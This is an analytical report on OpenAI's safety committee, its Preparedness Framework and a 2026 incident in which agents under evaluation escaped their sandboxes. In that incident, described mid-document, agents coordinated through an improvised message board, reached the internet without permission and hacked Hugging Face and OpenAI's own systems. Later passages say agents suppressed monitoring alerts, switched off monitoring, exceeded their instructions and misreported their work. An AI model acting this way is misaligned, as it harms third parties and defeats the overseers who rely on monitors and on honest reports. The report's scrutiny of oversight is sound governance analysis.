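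The framework lists safeguards for High capability and describes how OpenAI might test them, but it lists none for Critical capability. Instead, it instructs OpenAI to stop development until the company has specified which safeguards would be sufficient, and states that OpenAI expects to update the document before any model reaches that level. Events in August and September 2026 moved faster than this plan.

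| What the framework provides for a Critical model | What happened with Astra |
|---|---|
| OpenAI halts further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | OpenAI paused work that fell short of its new controls, while other work continued |
| OpenAI expects to update the framework before a model reaches Critical | OpenAI rated Astra Critical with the April 2025 version still in force |
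| The Safety Advisory Group judges the safeguards, management decides, and the committee oversees the decision | OpenAI announced that the safeguards were sufficient without naming who had decided |

Whether OpenAI broke its own rule on halting development depends on what counts as specifying a safeguard. The company can argue that its August posts specified safeguards by listing isolated test environments, encryption, restricted network access and monitoring. The framework does not require the list to appear in its own text. OpenAI can also point out that in August it had not yet made a Critical rating, though it could not rule one out. The wording about the missing update, "expect", is also weaker than a promise.

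Not For Private Gain replies that OpenAI improvised these measures "at the moment of need", whereas the framework's standards are meant to exist beforehand. This is the better argument about the framework's purpose, because a company that writes a standard while preparing to launch a model can write one that the model will pass. OpenAI has a decent defense based on the framework's wording, but the framework did little to limit its choice of safeguards for Astra.

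OpenAI slowed its work when tests suggested that Astra might cross a threshold the company had defined more than a year earlier. Adam Gleave, head of the AI safety organization FAR.AI, thought the new measures, if OpenAI implemented them well, were "probably enough to prevent the current generation of agents from causing harm". He was less sure that OpenAI could keep pace with later ones. Brianna Rosen of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy objected that "an effective pacing strategy cannot be improvised during a crisis". Both comments appear in eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*.

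Without a Critical standard, the committee had to judge for itself whether Astra's safeguards were enough. For a High model, its members can compare management's proposal with a published list. The committee could have used its halt power to insist on a revised framework before the launch, but Astra came out before the framework was revised. Either management did not comply with such a demand or, more likely, the committee never made one or accepted the August measures as a substitute.

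Another clause in the framework could matter in a future dispute. It lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release. It must also find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The clause does not mention the committee, but the committee could still use its power to halt a release if, for example, management relaxed its rules because a rival had released a model with weak protection against cyberattacks.

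The other concerns which launches need a review under the framework. The framework covers new frontier models, and also significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing one if the earlier safety reports no longer fit. The Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision in unclear cases. On 29 September, the day after confirming that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. An agent that works continuously may create risks that a chatbot with the same model does not, and a committee that reviewed only new models could miss this kind of launch.

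OpenAI has a second, weaker set of rules, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. The coalition Not For Private Gain compared it with the Preparedness Framework. The newer document omits the commitment to stop development at the Critical level. The Preparedness Framework provides for outside testing in some cases, while the newer document says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". OpenAI risks penalties under California law if it breaks the newer rules. The coalition took the difference as a sign that OpenAI was less committed to the older rules, but a company may also have an innocent reason to keep voluntary promises out of a document that regulators can enforce. Either way, the committee may be the only body with the authority to hold management to the stricter rules.

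On 18 August OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. OpenAI had committed to review the document at least once a year, but had last updated it sixteen months before. The company does not appear to have published a revision by early December 2026. Its November post describes some of what a revision might contain, including reviews at each stage and "safety cases", or structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. But a blog post that describes current practice is easier to change than a framework, and this one is vague about the committee's role.

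A useful revision would set safeguards for Critical models before OpenAI builds the next one. It would also include the terms the attorneys general negotiated, by naming the Foundation's committee and stating which decisions need its approval.

### What two formal requests can show

The committee made two formal requests in twenty months, though OpenAI releases models often. That count is a poor measure of the committee's strength, because management can change its plans before the committee objects.

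Suppose OpenAI finishes ten models and three have a serious flaw. If management knows the committee would stop all three, it fixes them before the review. If management knows the committee would let them through, it submits them as they are. The committee objects to no models in either case, but in the second case OpenAI releases three flawed ones.

A high count would be just as hard to interpret, because the committee might be strict or management might be bringing it careless work. If the committee is strong and management is competent, formal objections should occur mainly when management misjudges what the committee will accept or when members notice something the staff missed. Two requests would be consistent with that, but equally consistent with a committee that occasionally asks for a short delay and otherwise approves what it receives.

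OpenAI has staff who could catch problems early. Lopatto and Field reported Kolter's testimony that about 200 people worked on safety, including a preparedness team that dealt with the framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded that team in July, and the company's reply that the team remained. If the Financial Times was right, the committee lost part of this early check, which makes a low number of objections less reassuring.

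The decisions of 2026 show that management will sometimes delay a model without any publicly known order from the committee. It is unclear whether management did so because it feared such an order, since after July OpenAI also had to worry about the White House, the attorneys general, its customers and another embarrassing attack. Any of these concerns could have made it just as cautious without the committee.

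GPT-6.1 Astra is also a limited test of whether the committee would put safety ahead of sales. A model that exceeds its instructions and reports its work poorly is a bad product as well as unsafe, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold it back. Safety and sales were more likely to conflict over the loss of monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, because most customers never see the monitoring and would not miss it. OpenAI had reasonable arguments for releasing that model anyway, and the committee may have examined them closely and agreed. The members' questions about monitoring would be more informative than the number of times they have voted to delay.

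The two formal requests would be much more informative if Kolter or OpenAI disclosed how long each delay lasted and whether the Safety Advisory Group and management had already cleared the model when the committee asked for more time. The length matters because Weissman's view allows for short delays. If the model had been cleared, the committee changed a decision that the company had made, but if management was still testing it and expected to need another week anyway, the request changed almost nothing.

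## What the committee learns before a release

The committee can object only to dangers it knows about. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is the best public test of how well informed the committee is, because the harm came from models that OpenAI was still evaluating. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a committee that reviewed only launches would not have considered it.

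OpenAI published its account on 26 August in a summary post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of advanced AI, published their own investigation the same day.

### Warnings from May to early July

OpenAI trains and tests its models as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. The agents work in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet unless a task requires it and, in most cases, away from one another. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file used a software service shared by many sandboxes to leave a note asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the service into an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet without permission. Around that time an internal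 team noticed both the message board and the internet access.

*OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were getting online. That is accurate, but the published timeline shows only that one team knew. Nothing public shows that the team told senior management, the PBC's board or the committee.

On 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation gained administrator access to the shared service. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity the next day, and responders traced it to the evaluation and the message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". OpenAI has not disclosed whether the staff consulted anyone more senior. It is also unknown whether the committee heard about the alert before the attack.

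The agents kept their access for another week, until their heavy use of the service knocked it offline on 4 July. Responders discovered the takeover on 5 July, shut the service down and fixed the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

The committee had a much stronger claim to a briefing on 5 July than in May. The May matter was a note from one agent to another, which would be unusual to bring to a board committee. By 5 July, OpenAI's own models had taken over part of its research infrastructure, and someone had to decide whether to continue testing them. OpenAI has not named the person who approved the restart, and there is no public record that the committee knew about the takeover or the restart.

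A briefing that week might still have left out the main danger. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered, although responders had identified it on 27 June. If those leaders had called Kolter on 6 July, they would probably have described a security flaw that engineers were fixing, but they could not have told him that agents were cooperating to get around their restrictions.

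OpenAI began previewing GPT-5.6 Sol on the day the agents gained administrator access and released it publicly close to the start of the attack. Sol agents later played a smaller part in the break-in. It is not publicly known whether the committee reviewed Sol's launch or, if so, whether anyone mentioned the June alert and the July takeover.

OpenAI could reply that customers get Sol with protections that were off during the evaluation. In a test OpenAI designed after the attack, the standard ChatGPT setup could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise the systems around it. A fully informed committee might therefore have approved the launch, but it might also have asked OpenAI to run that test first.

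### The attack and its discovery

By 8 July the agents had rebuilt their message board and were back on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 had joined the attack.

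Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents set off an alert on 19 July by attacking the company's own systems, where they read 956 stored secrets. Investigators connected the two attacks on 20 July, and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

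For the week after the break-in, management apparently did not know that OpenAI's own agents were responsible, so it could not have told the committee. A stricter duty to report would not have helped that week, but better monitoring might have. OpenAI had not switched on its chain-of-thought monitors for these evaluations, and it later estimated that their current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

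Some of the causes were probably too technical for any board committee to find. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed old training records and found that agents had increasingly probed the limits of their surroundings during one training run, and that the training had reinforced this behavior. Nobody could have included this finding in a briefing before the attack.

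### The committee's part in the investigation

OpenAI first connected the committee with the incident on 21 July, when it announced a thorough review with outside advisers and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee" (OpenAI, 2026). Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who repeated this three days later. Both statements concern the committee's work after the attack and don't indicate what its members knew beforehand.

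The summary post of 26 August credits the security firm CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood but does not mention the committee. According to the technical report, OpenAI's teams reported regularly to "executive leadership" during the response, and CrowdStrike was among the experts who assisted the company's outside lawyers. The committee may have received the same briefings. It may also have set the questions and sent back drafts, or just read the finished report. The committee does not appear to have published its own findings by early December 2026.

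The narrow scope of the outside investigation is a reason to doubt that the committee pushed very hard. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period begins on the day the evaluations resumed, so it leaves out the sightings in May, the advice of 27 June and the discovery of the takeover on 5 July. It also leaves out the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, as the LessWrong commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* pointed out.

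The independent investigators therefore studied mainly what the agents did after the restart. A committee that oversees management would be at least as interested in how people allowed the restart. Because it oversaw the review, the committee was well placed to ask the investigators to cover a longer period, but there is no public sign that it did. OpenAI covered the earlier weeks in its own report. On 26 August, the company was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, which is the part of the inquiry that bears most directly on management.

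Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that government inquiries that focus on the models' behavior rather than managers' decisions risk building OpenAI's defense for it. By early November the investigators included a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. Senator Josh Hawley, who leads the Senate inquiry, called the decision to continue testing "reckless" and asked OpenAI for records of how it handled rogue AI activity, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. If Hawley obtains and publishes those records, they could show when the committee first heard of the problem.

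OpenAI has conceded that its staff did not pass on warnings well. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the summary post the same day that they "should have". The second wording is a real admission, since it implies that people at the company had enough information to act.

The company has since begun expecting responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the on-call staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. If the new rule had applied to that alert, they would have had to show that it was false to keep the evaluation running.

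OpenAI also promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run or approve restarting it, but it did not mention the committee in that passage. Part-time directors can't make a decision in 30 minutes in the middle of the night, but there is usually more time before a restart. In July, two days passed between the discovery of the takeover and the resumption of the evaluations, which was enough time for four or five people to confer by phone.

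### Staff and the support agreement

The committee's members serve part-time. Reading all 70,000 messages and files, at ten seconds each, would have taken one member about 194 hours, or nearly five full-time weeks.

Even full-time experts struggled with the material. The three researchers who carried out the METR and Redwood investigation spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Committee members don't need to read the raw records themselves, but someone working for them must be able to, or they have no way to check management's summary.

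In September 2026 the Foundation's only publicly known staff worked on grantmaking and general operations, according to Not For Private Gain. The Foundation began hiring full-time staff in March, and its recruits have included Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI cofounder who leads its grantmaking on resilience to AI, and Jacob Trefethen, who leads its work on life sciences. The committee may have helpers whom OpenAI has not announced, but the Foundation publicized its grantmaking staff and, after the attack, had good reason to publicize any oversight staff too.

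The Foundation can afford to hire analysts. The coalition valued its stake in the PBC at close to $200 billion, and the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year. Twenty analysts costing $1 million each per year would take 2 percent of that $1 billion.

The PBC gives the Foundation free support, including staff, under a contract called the Support and Services Agreement. The Foundation's board has the last word on what the Foundation needs, so the PBC can't refuse a reasonable request for five engineers on the ground that it needs them to finish a product.

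This makes it harder to blame the company alone for the apparent lack of staff. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on its duty to support the nonprofit. That rating would be too lenient if the Foundation had asked for analysts and the PBC had refused. It seems more likely that the Foundation never asked, or asked for very little. In that case the failure is mainly the responsibility of the Foundation's board, most of whose members also sit on the board of the company that would supply the engineers.

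OpenAI has not published the agreement, so outsiders don't know how quickly the PBC must respond or whether the committee can make a request itself. If requests have to go through the full board, Kolter and Christiano need support from four dual directors to get an analyst, even when those directors don't think one is necessary.

The committee could ask for independent testing of a new model, but it would need people who can design the test and interpret the results. Kolter and Christiano have the expertise to do some of this themselves, but probably not the time.

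Taylor testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and indicated that it had no staff dedicated to AI safety research. So two months before the attack, a committee member who doubted a safety test had no safety researcher at the Foundation to consult, and would have had to ask the company that ran the test or someone outside.

His remark that the PBC "ensures safety" is only partly consistent with the agreements. The PBC employs the people who test models and build safeguards, but the nonprofit's committee is supposed to oversee their work. As chair of both boards, Taylor would have a large say in whether to hire staff for that oversight.

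### Oversight without running operations

OpenAI can reasonably reply to much of this that a board committee oversees operations and does not have to run them. In the o1 review that OpenAI described in 2024, the committee's members examined launch criteria and test results but did not run the tests. On this view, on-call staff should decide whether to stop a test, managers should decide how to repair a server, and the committee should make sure both groups have sensible rules and follow them.

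This division of labor makes sense because a committee that took part in daily decisions would later have to judge its own work and would receive far too many alerts. California's attorney general counts the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the committee had met to discuss each incident, it might have paid less attention to the serious ones.

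But overseers who leave operations to others need a reliable way to learn when operations go wrong. Delaware's Supreme Court considered this problem in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), after three people died after eating contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries. According to the complaint, managers had received warnings about contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no procedure requiring managers to report such warnings to it. The court let a stockholder's suit against the directors go ahead. It expected directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring and reporting on a risk so central to the business, though not to inspect the factories themselves.

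OpenAI has done more than Blue Bell had. It has a safety committee, and the committee's chair, Kolter, is entitled to the safety information that the PBC's directors receive. But that right covers only what reaches the directors. For Kolter to be entitled to the warning about the message board, the team that noticed it in May would have had to tell its managers, who would then have to tell executives, who would then have to tell the PBC's board. By early July, the warning had not reached even the leaders of incident response.

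A simple rule could shorten that route by requiring staff to notify the committee within a day whenever a model reached the internet without permission or gained administrator access to OpenAI's systems. Managers would also have to notify the committee before restarting any test they had halted for such a reason. Under this rule, the committee would have received notices in late May, on 5 July and before the evaluations resumed on 7 July. It could have asked questions each time while leaving every operational decision to the staff.

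An obvious question for the committee was which tests OpenAI ran without monitoring a model's reasoning. Asking it required no technical knowledge of the message board, and an honest answer would have exposed the gap that let the attack go unnoticed. The reply about oversight therefore doesn't excuse the committee's apparent absence before the attack. Either members knew about the unmonitored evaluations and accepted them, which was poor judgment, or they didn't know, and their oversight missed one of the company's largest risks.

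### The embedded assessors

Outside experts could give the committee a second source of information. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations whose researchers will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company as "embedded assessors." They will focus on models in training and internal use, where the Hugging Face attack began.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limit |
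|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The study is narrower than the one METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for misaligned behavior | Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
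| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

The published terms do not establish that any of the four assessors will report to the committee. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and quotes the terms at length, thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work for OpenAI. Apollo will publish two reports. METR will set its own priorities within the training run it examines, but that does not give it a separate way to report to the Foundation. OpenAI wrote that its procedures balance deep access with "security, confidentiality, oversight" and the assessors' independence, but it is unclear from that wording whose oversight it meant.

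Apollo's terms show most clearly what happens in a disagreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a report, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish information it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

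These useful protections rely on publicity. An assessor who loses an argument with OpenAI can tell readers that something is missing, but the terms as Apollo describes them don't offer an appeal to Kolter's committee. At listed companies in the United States, a committee of independent directors hires the outside financial auditor and receives its reports, so that managers don't control the people who check their accounts. OpenAI's safety committee could do the same with its assessors, and the Foundation could easily afford to hire them itself.

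The committee also cannot rely on public disclosure in the cases where it most needs the information. The model that led the Hugging Face attack was internal-only. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed a danger in a similar model, it could not tell the public. OpenAI's managers would know, but the committee would learn of the finding only if they passed it on. The committee's own proceedings are confidential, so secrecy would be a poor reason to withhold the finding from it.

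Critics have focused on the assessors' limited access. In September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

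That restriction would have mattered in May, when an internal team knew the most but its observations had not reached the right leaders. An assessor who could read staff messages might have found those observations. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

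Employees may also hesitate to talk. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with the METR investigation, ostensibly over how they shared information in an outside collaboration. He did not claim to know whether the dismissals were justified, but he expected them to discourage others. All three researchers regarded the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why assessors were still negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman had committed to much more.

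Mowshowitz welcomed the four assessments but noted that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR had asked to study internal incidents, citing Hugging Face as its example, but OpenAI instead agreed to a study of one training run. No assessor is assigned to find out why the warnings of May and June stopped where they did, or whether the next warning would reach the committee.

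Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027. Transluce would receive information on how safety test results influence decisions to release a model. If that information includes the papers OpenAI prepares for the committee, Transluce could compare them with the original test results and see what, if anything, management left out.

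## Who can enforce the conditions

If managers left bad test results out of the committee's papers, or launched a model over its objection, the Foundation's board would be the first body able to respond. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the PBC's board. The main outsiders who could act are the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who made the committee's powers a condition of the recapitalization and can go to court. But the agreements entitle them to more information about changes in OpenAI's corporate structure than about its models.

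### What California can demand

The memorandum that the California Attorney General signed in October 2025 gives his office these tools:

| Paragraph | What California gets | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority | No minimum period and no right to refuse |
| 17 | A public report from the PBC at least once a year on progress toward its mission | No required contents and no due date |
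| 18 | Meetings twice a year with Foundation directors and every quarter with senior PBC staff | The directors come from the Mission & Strategy Committee, not from the safety committee |
| 19 | 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to certain corporate changes | Changes to the committee are not on the list |
| 20 | Outside experts at the Foundation's expense | Only for changes that need 21 days' notice |
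| 24 | Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco | The PBC did not sign |
| 27 | The memorandum lasts until both parties agree in writing to end it | A later attorney general could agree |

Four kinds of change require 21 days' notice: a change of control of the PBC, a change to its mission, a charter amendment that weakens the Class N shares, and a move of either headquarters out of California. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Bonta counted OpenAI's promise to stay in the state among his main gains. His office would have three weeks and paid experts to study a plan to move the head office to Texas, but it might get only one day's notice of a plan to take away the committee's power to halt releases.

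The length of notice matters because the attorney general can ask a court to stop a change before it takes effect. A notice that omits material facts does not count as filed, so OpenAI cannot start the 21-day period with a vague letter. Nothing in paragraph 19 requires the Foundation to wait for the attorney general's decision once the 21 days are over, although paragraph 20 has it pay the state's costs of "making the determination", which suggests that he decides something.

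The quarterly meetings may give Bonta a useful way to check on the committee. OpenAI must help set the agenda and give the state "timely information about its operations", so he could ask which launches the committee had reviewed and whether it had asked for changes. Kolter does not have to attend. The PBC's senior staff or Foundation directors would answer, and those directors might not sit on the safety committee.

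The memorandum sets no fine for a broken promise. The attorney general would have to ask the court to order the Foundation to comply, for example by restoring a power it had taken from the committee. Under the memorandum, the court could reach the PBC only through the Foundation. A lawyer for the business, OpenAI OpCo deputy general counsel Renny Hwang, signed the memorandum for the Foundation.

A case against the PBC for launching a model without required approval would be much easier than a case against the committee for approving a dangerous one. If the PBC skipped approval, the attorney general could compare the launch with the approval contract, which his office is entitled to have. If the committee approved a dangerous model, the state would have to argue that its members had breached their duties to the mission, because the memorandum allows the committee to stop a release but does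 not require it to. Courts usually defer to directors who informed themselves and acted in good faith, so the state would need something like minutes showing that members had ignored the test results or worried about revenue. It could subpoena the committee's minutes, which the public cannot see.

Bonta also kept a more drastic option: he could try to challenge the recapitalization itself if OpenAI had misled him. He agreed not to object to it on the understanding that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information, and he reserved all his other rights. But a court would be reluctant to unwind the transaction now, so the threat of a challenge is probably more useful in negotiations than in court. SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months after the memorandum, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*, and other investors have also relied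 on the new structure.

EyesOnOpenAI (2026), the coalition of nonprofits that had opposed the settlement, asked Bonta in May to revisit it. The group thought evidence from *Musk v. Altman* showed that OpenAI was abandoning its charitable mission for profit.

### Delaware's position

The Delaware Department of Justice's summary of the conditions lists one monitoring tool, advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". It does not mention regular meetings, annual reports or paid experts.

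Jennings has a stronger basis for action in state law. As the representative of the Foundation's beneficiaries, she can sue directors who neglect its mission without having to show that they broke one of her conditions. One of her predecessors, Charles Oberly, brought the case against a family foundation's directors that became *Oberly v. Kirby*. Delaware's courts have long experience with disputes between companies and their directors, which would help if her case depended on a dual director's loyalties.

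Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* described California's case as the first by any state, so Jennings had not sued over the cyberattacks by mid-November 2026. Reuters also reported that multiple attorneys general, whom it did not name, were investigating breaches tied to OpenAI's models. Jennings may be one of them.

Officials in other states have put pressure on OpenAI without relying on the 2025 conditions. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced a joint letter from several states arguing that the company may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. Any state can enforce such laws. Only California and Delaware made agreements about the committee, so Jennings could investigate questions that Pennsylvania has no obvious way to raise, such as whether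 the committee approved a particular launch.

### The Foundation, investors and the public

If the Foundation sued the PBC for breaking the approval contract, money would be a poor remedy. A model launched without approval might sell well and raise the value of the Foundation's shares, so the Foundation would struggle to show a financial loss. It would need a court order to stop the launch or withdraw the model, and it would have to move quickly.

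The full board would normally decide whether to sue, unless it had delegated that decision or the contract gave the committee its own right to sue. An outvoted director could not easily sue alone. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), Delaware's Supreme Court refused to let a director sue on a corporation's behalf merely because he was a director. That case concerned a business corporation, but a court might well apply the same reasoning to the Foundation. If Kolter and Christiano believed the PBC had ignored the committee and the other directors would not act, they would probably do best to go to one of the attorneys general.

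Investors also have a limited right to sue. Under Delaware's statute, stockholders who together own at least 2 percent of a public benefit corporation can sue on its behalf if its directors fail to balance profit against the public benefit. The mission-only rule replaces that balancing on safety questions, and it is unclear whether the 2 percent minimum would also apply to a suit to enforce it. Most investors would have little reason to bring such a suit, because the rule requires directors to disregard investors' financial interests.

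Members of the public generally cannot enforce the conditions. The law leaves enforcement to the attorney general because, if every beneficiary could sue, the Foundation could face a lawsuit over any decision that somebody disliked. Under Delaware's statute, directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in its public purpose. The California memorandum also limits its terms to the two parties that signed it.

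There are exceptions for people with a special connection to a charity. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it money, got his case against the company to trial, but most people have no such history with it. Bonta's office declined to join Musk's case in April 2025 (The Star, *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2025). Groups without such a connection have had to ask the state to act for them, as in the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*, and the attorney general can refuse.

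A person injured by a model can still sue for the injury. OpenAI faces more than 30 suits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Reuters. These plaintiffs need to connect OpenAI's conduct to their harm, but not to show that a committee of the Foundation should have stopped a release. A court could decide their cases without considering the committee.

### California's lawsuit

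Bonta sued the Foundation and the PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The memorandum sends disputes to the same court, but he did not bring the case under the memorandum. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains two claims, one for public nuisance and one under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

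Neither of California's claims is for breach of the memorandum or of the directors' duties to the charity. The complaint's introduction doesn't mention the memorandum or the committee, and Elizabeth Kim, who signed the memorandum for Bonta, is not among the lawyers named on the first page. California could still try to show that OpenAI also violated charity law, because a practice that breaks another law can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. But its main accusations concern deception and danger.

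#### What the state alleges

California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. It says OpenAI protects the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes some of those protections when training and experimenting with models. The company assured people that it ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued testing when evidence showed that its safeguards were insufficient.

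That last allegation bears directly on the committee's job of overseeing OpenAI's safety processes during development. If California proves it, the committee either did not know that the company was breaking its own policies or knew and did not stop it. But the state can win without showing which, because the company's statements and conduct are enough to prove both claims.

The nuisance claim is about harm to the community. California argues that unsafe training and testing let OpenAI's agents into other people's systems, and that the potential harm outweighs the tests' social value, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, the state cites agents that obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. It also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that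 agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, the Associated Press reported.

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The number comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. As International Business Times UK noted, these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that reached the internet to look up an answer might count the same as one that broke into a company. Without descriptions of each incident, the total is a poor measure of how much damage the agents did, though 80 losses of control would be a lot for any board committee to have missed.

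California says OpenAI has refused to supply those descriptions. According to the complaint, the company answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The Los Angeles Times dates a subpoena to September and International Business Times UK dates one to October. Both may be right, since the state refers to more than one.

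This dispute also tests how useful the memorandum's information clause is. OpenAI promised to give the state timely information about its operations before their regular meetings, and dozens of escapes by its agents seem to qualify. Bonta either did not get the information he wanted from the meetings or chose not to rely on them. He ended up issuing subpoenas, which he could have done without the memorandum.

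#### What a court could order

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law and make its testing safe. It also wants OpenAI to return money and give up profits it obtained through unfair practices, and to pay civil penalties.

The total penalty would depend on how a court counts violations. California asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the Foundation and the PBC would together owe $400,000. But a court might instead count one violation for each customer whom OpenAI misled, and a million such customers would bring the total to $5 billion.

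An order about testing would matter more to the committee. It would bind the PBC directly, which the memorandum does not, and the company would be in contempt of court if it disobeyed. A court could require the PBC to monitor every evaluation of a dangerous model. It might also require managers to report escapes to the committee, though Bonta is not known to have asked for that. The parties could also agree to such a term in a settlement and have the court enter it as a judgment.

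California's lawsuit against both organizations has made it harder for the Foundation to discipline the PBC. If the Foundation investigated and concluded that the company had put speed ahead of safety, the state could use that conclusion against both. The Foundation's lawyers may well advise its directors to write down as little as possible during the case, even though written reasons would help the committee show that it had considered only the mission.

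#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's objection that the suit singles it out has some truth. Other developers have disclosed escapes by their own agents. METR has testified to Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). But a company can create a nuisance even if its competitors do the same thing, and California's deception claim depends on what OpenAI told the public about its own tests.

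The company also denies that it has been secretive. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that OpenAI had engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. In September it published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised there to favor openness "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters. OpenAI has published a great deal about the Hugging Face attack, but California complains that it has not given a full account of the others. The court had not ruled on either claim when the case was reported, and the allegations remain unproven.

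The Los Angeles Times reported that Bonta's office has asked anyone with information relevant to the case to come forward, so an employee who knows what the committee heard before July could tell the state.

### California's frontier AI law

Bonta could also act under SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report certain serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

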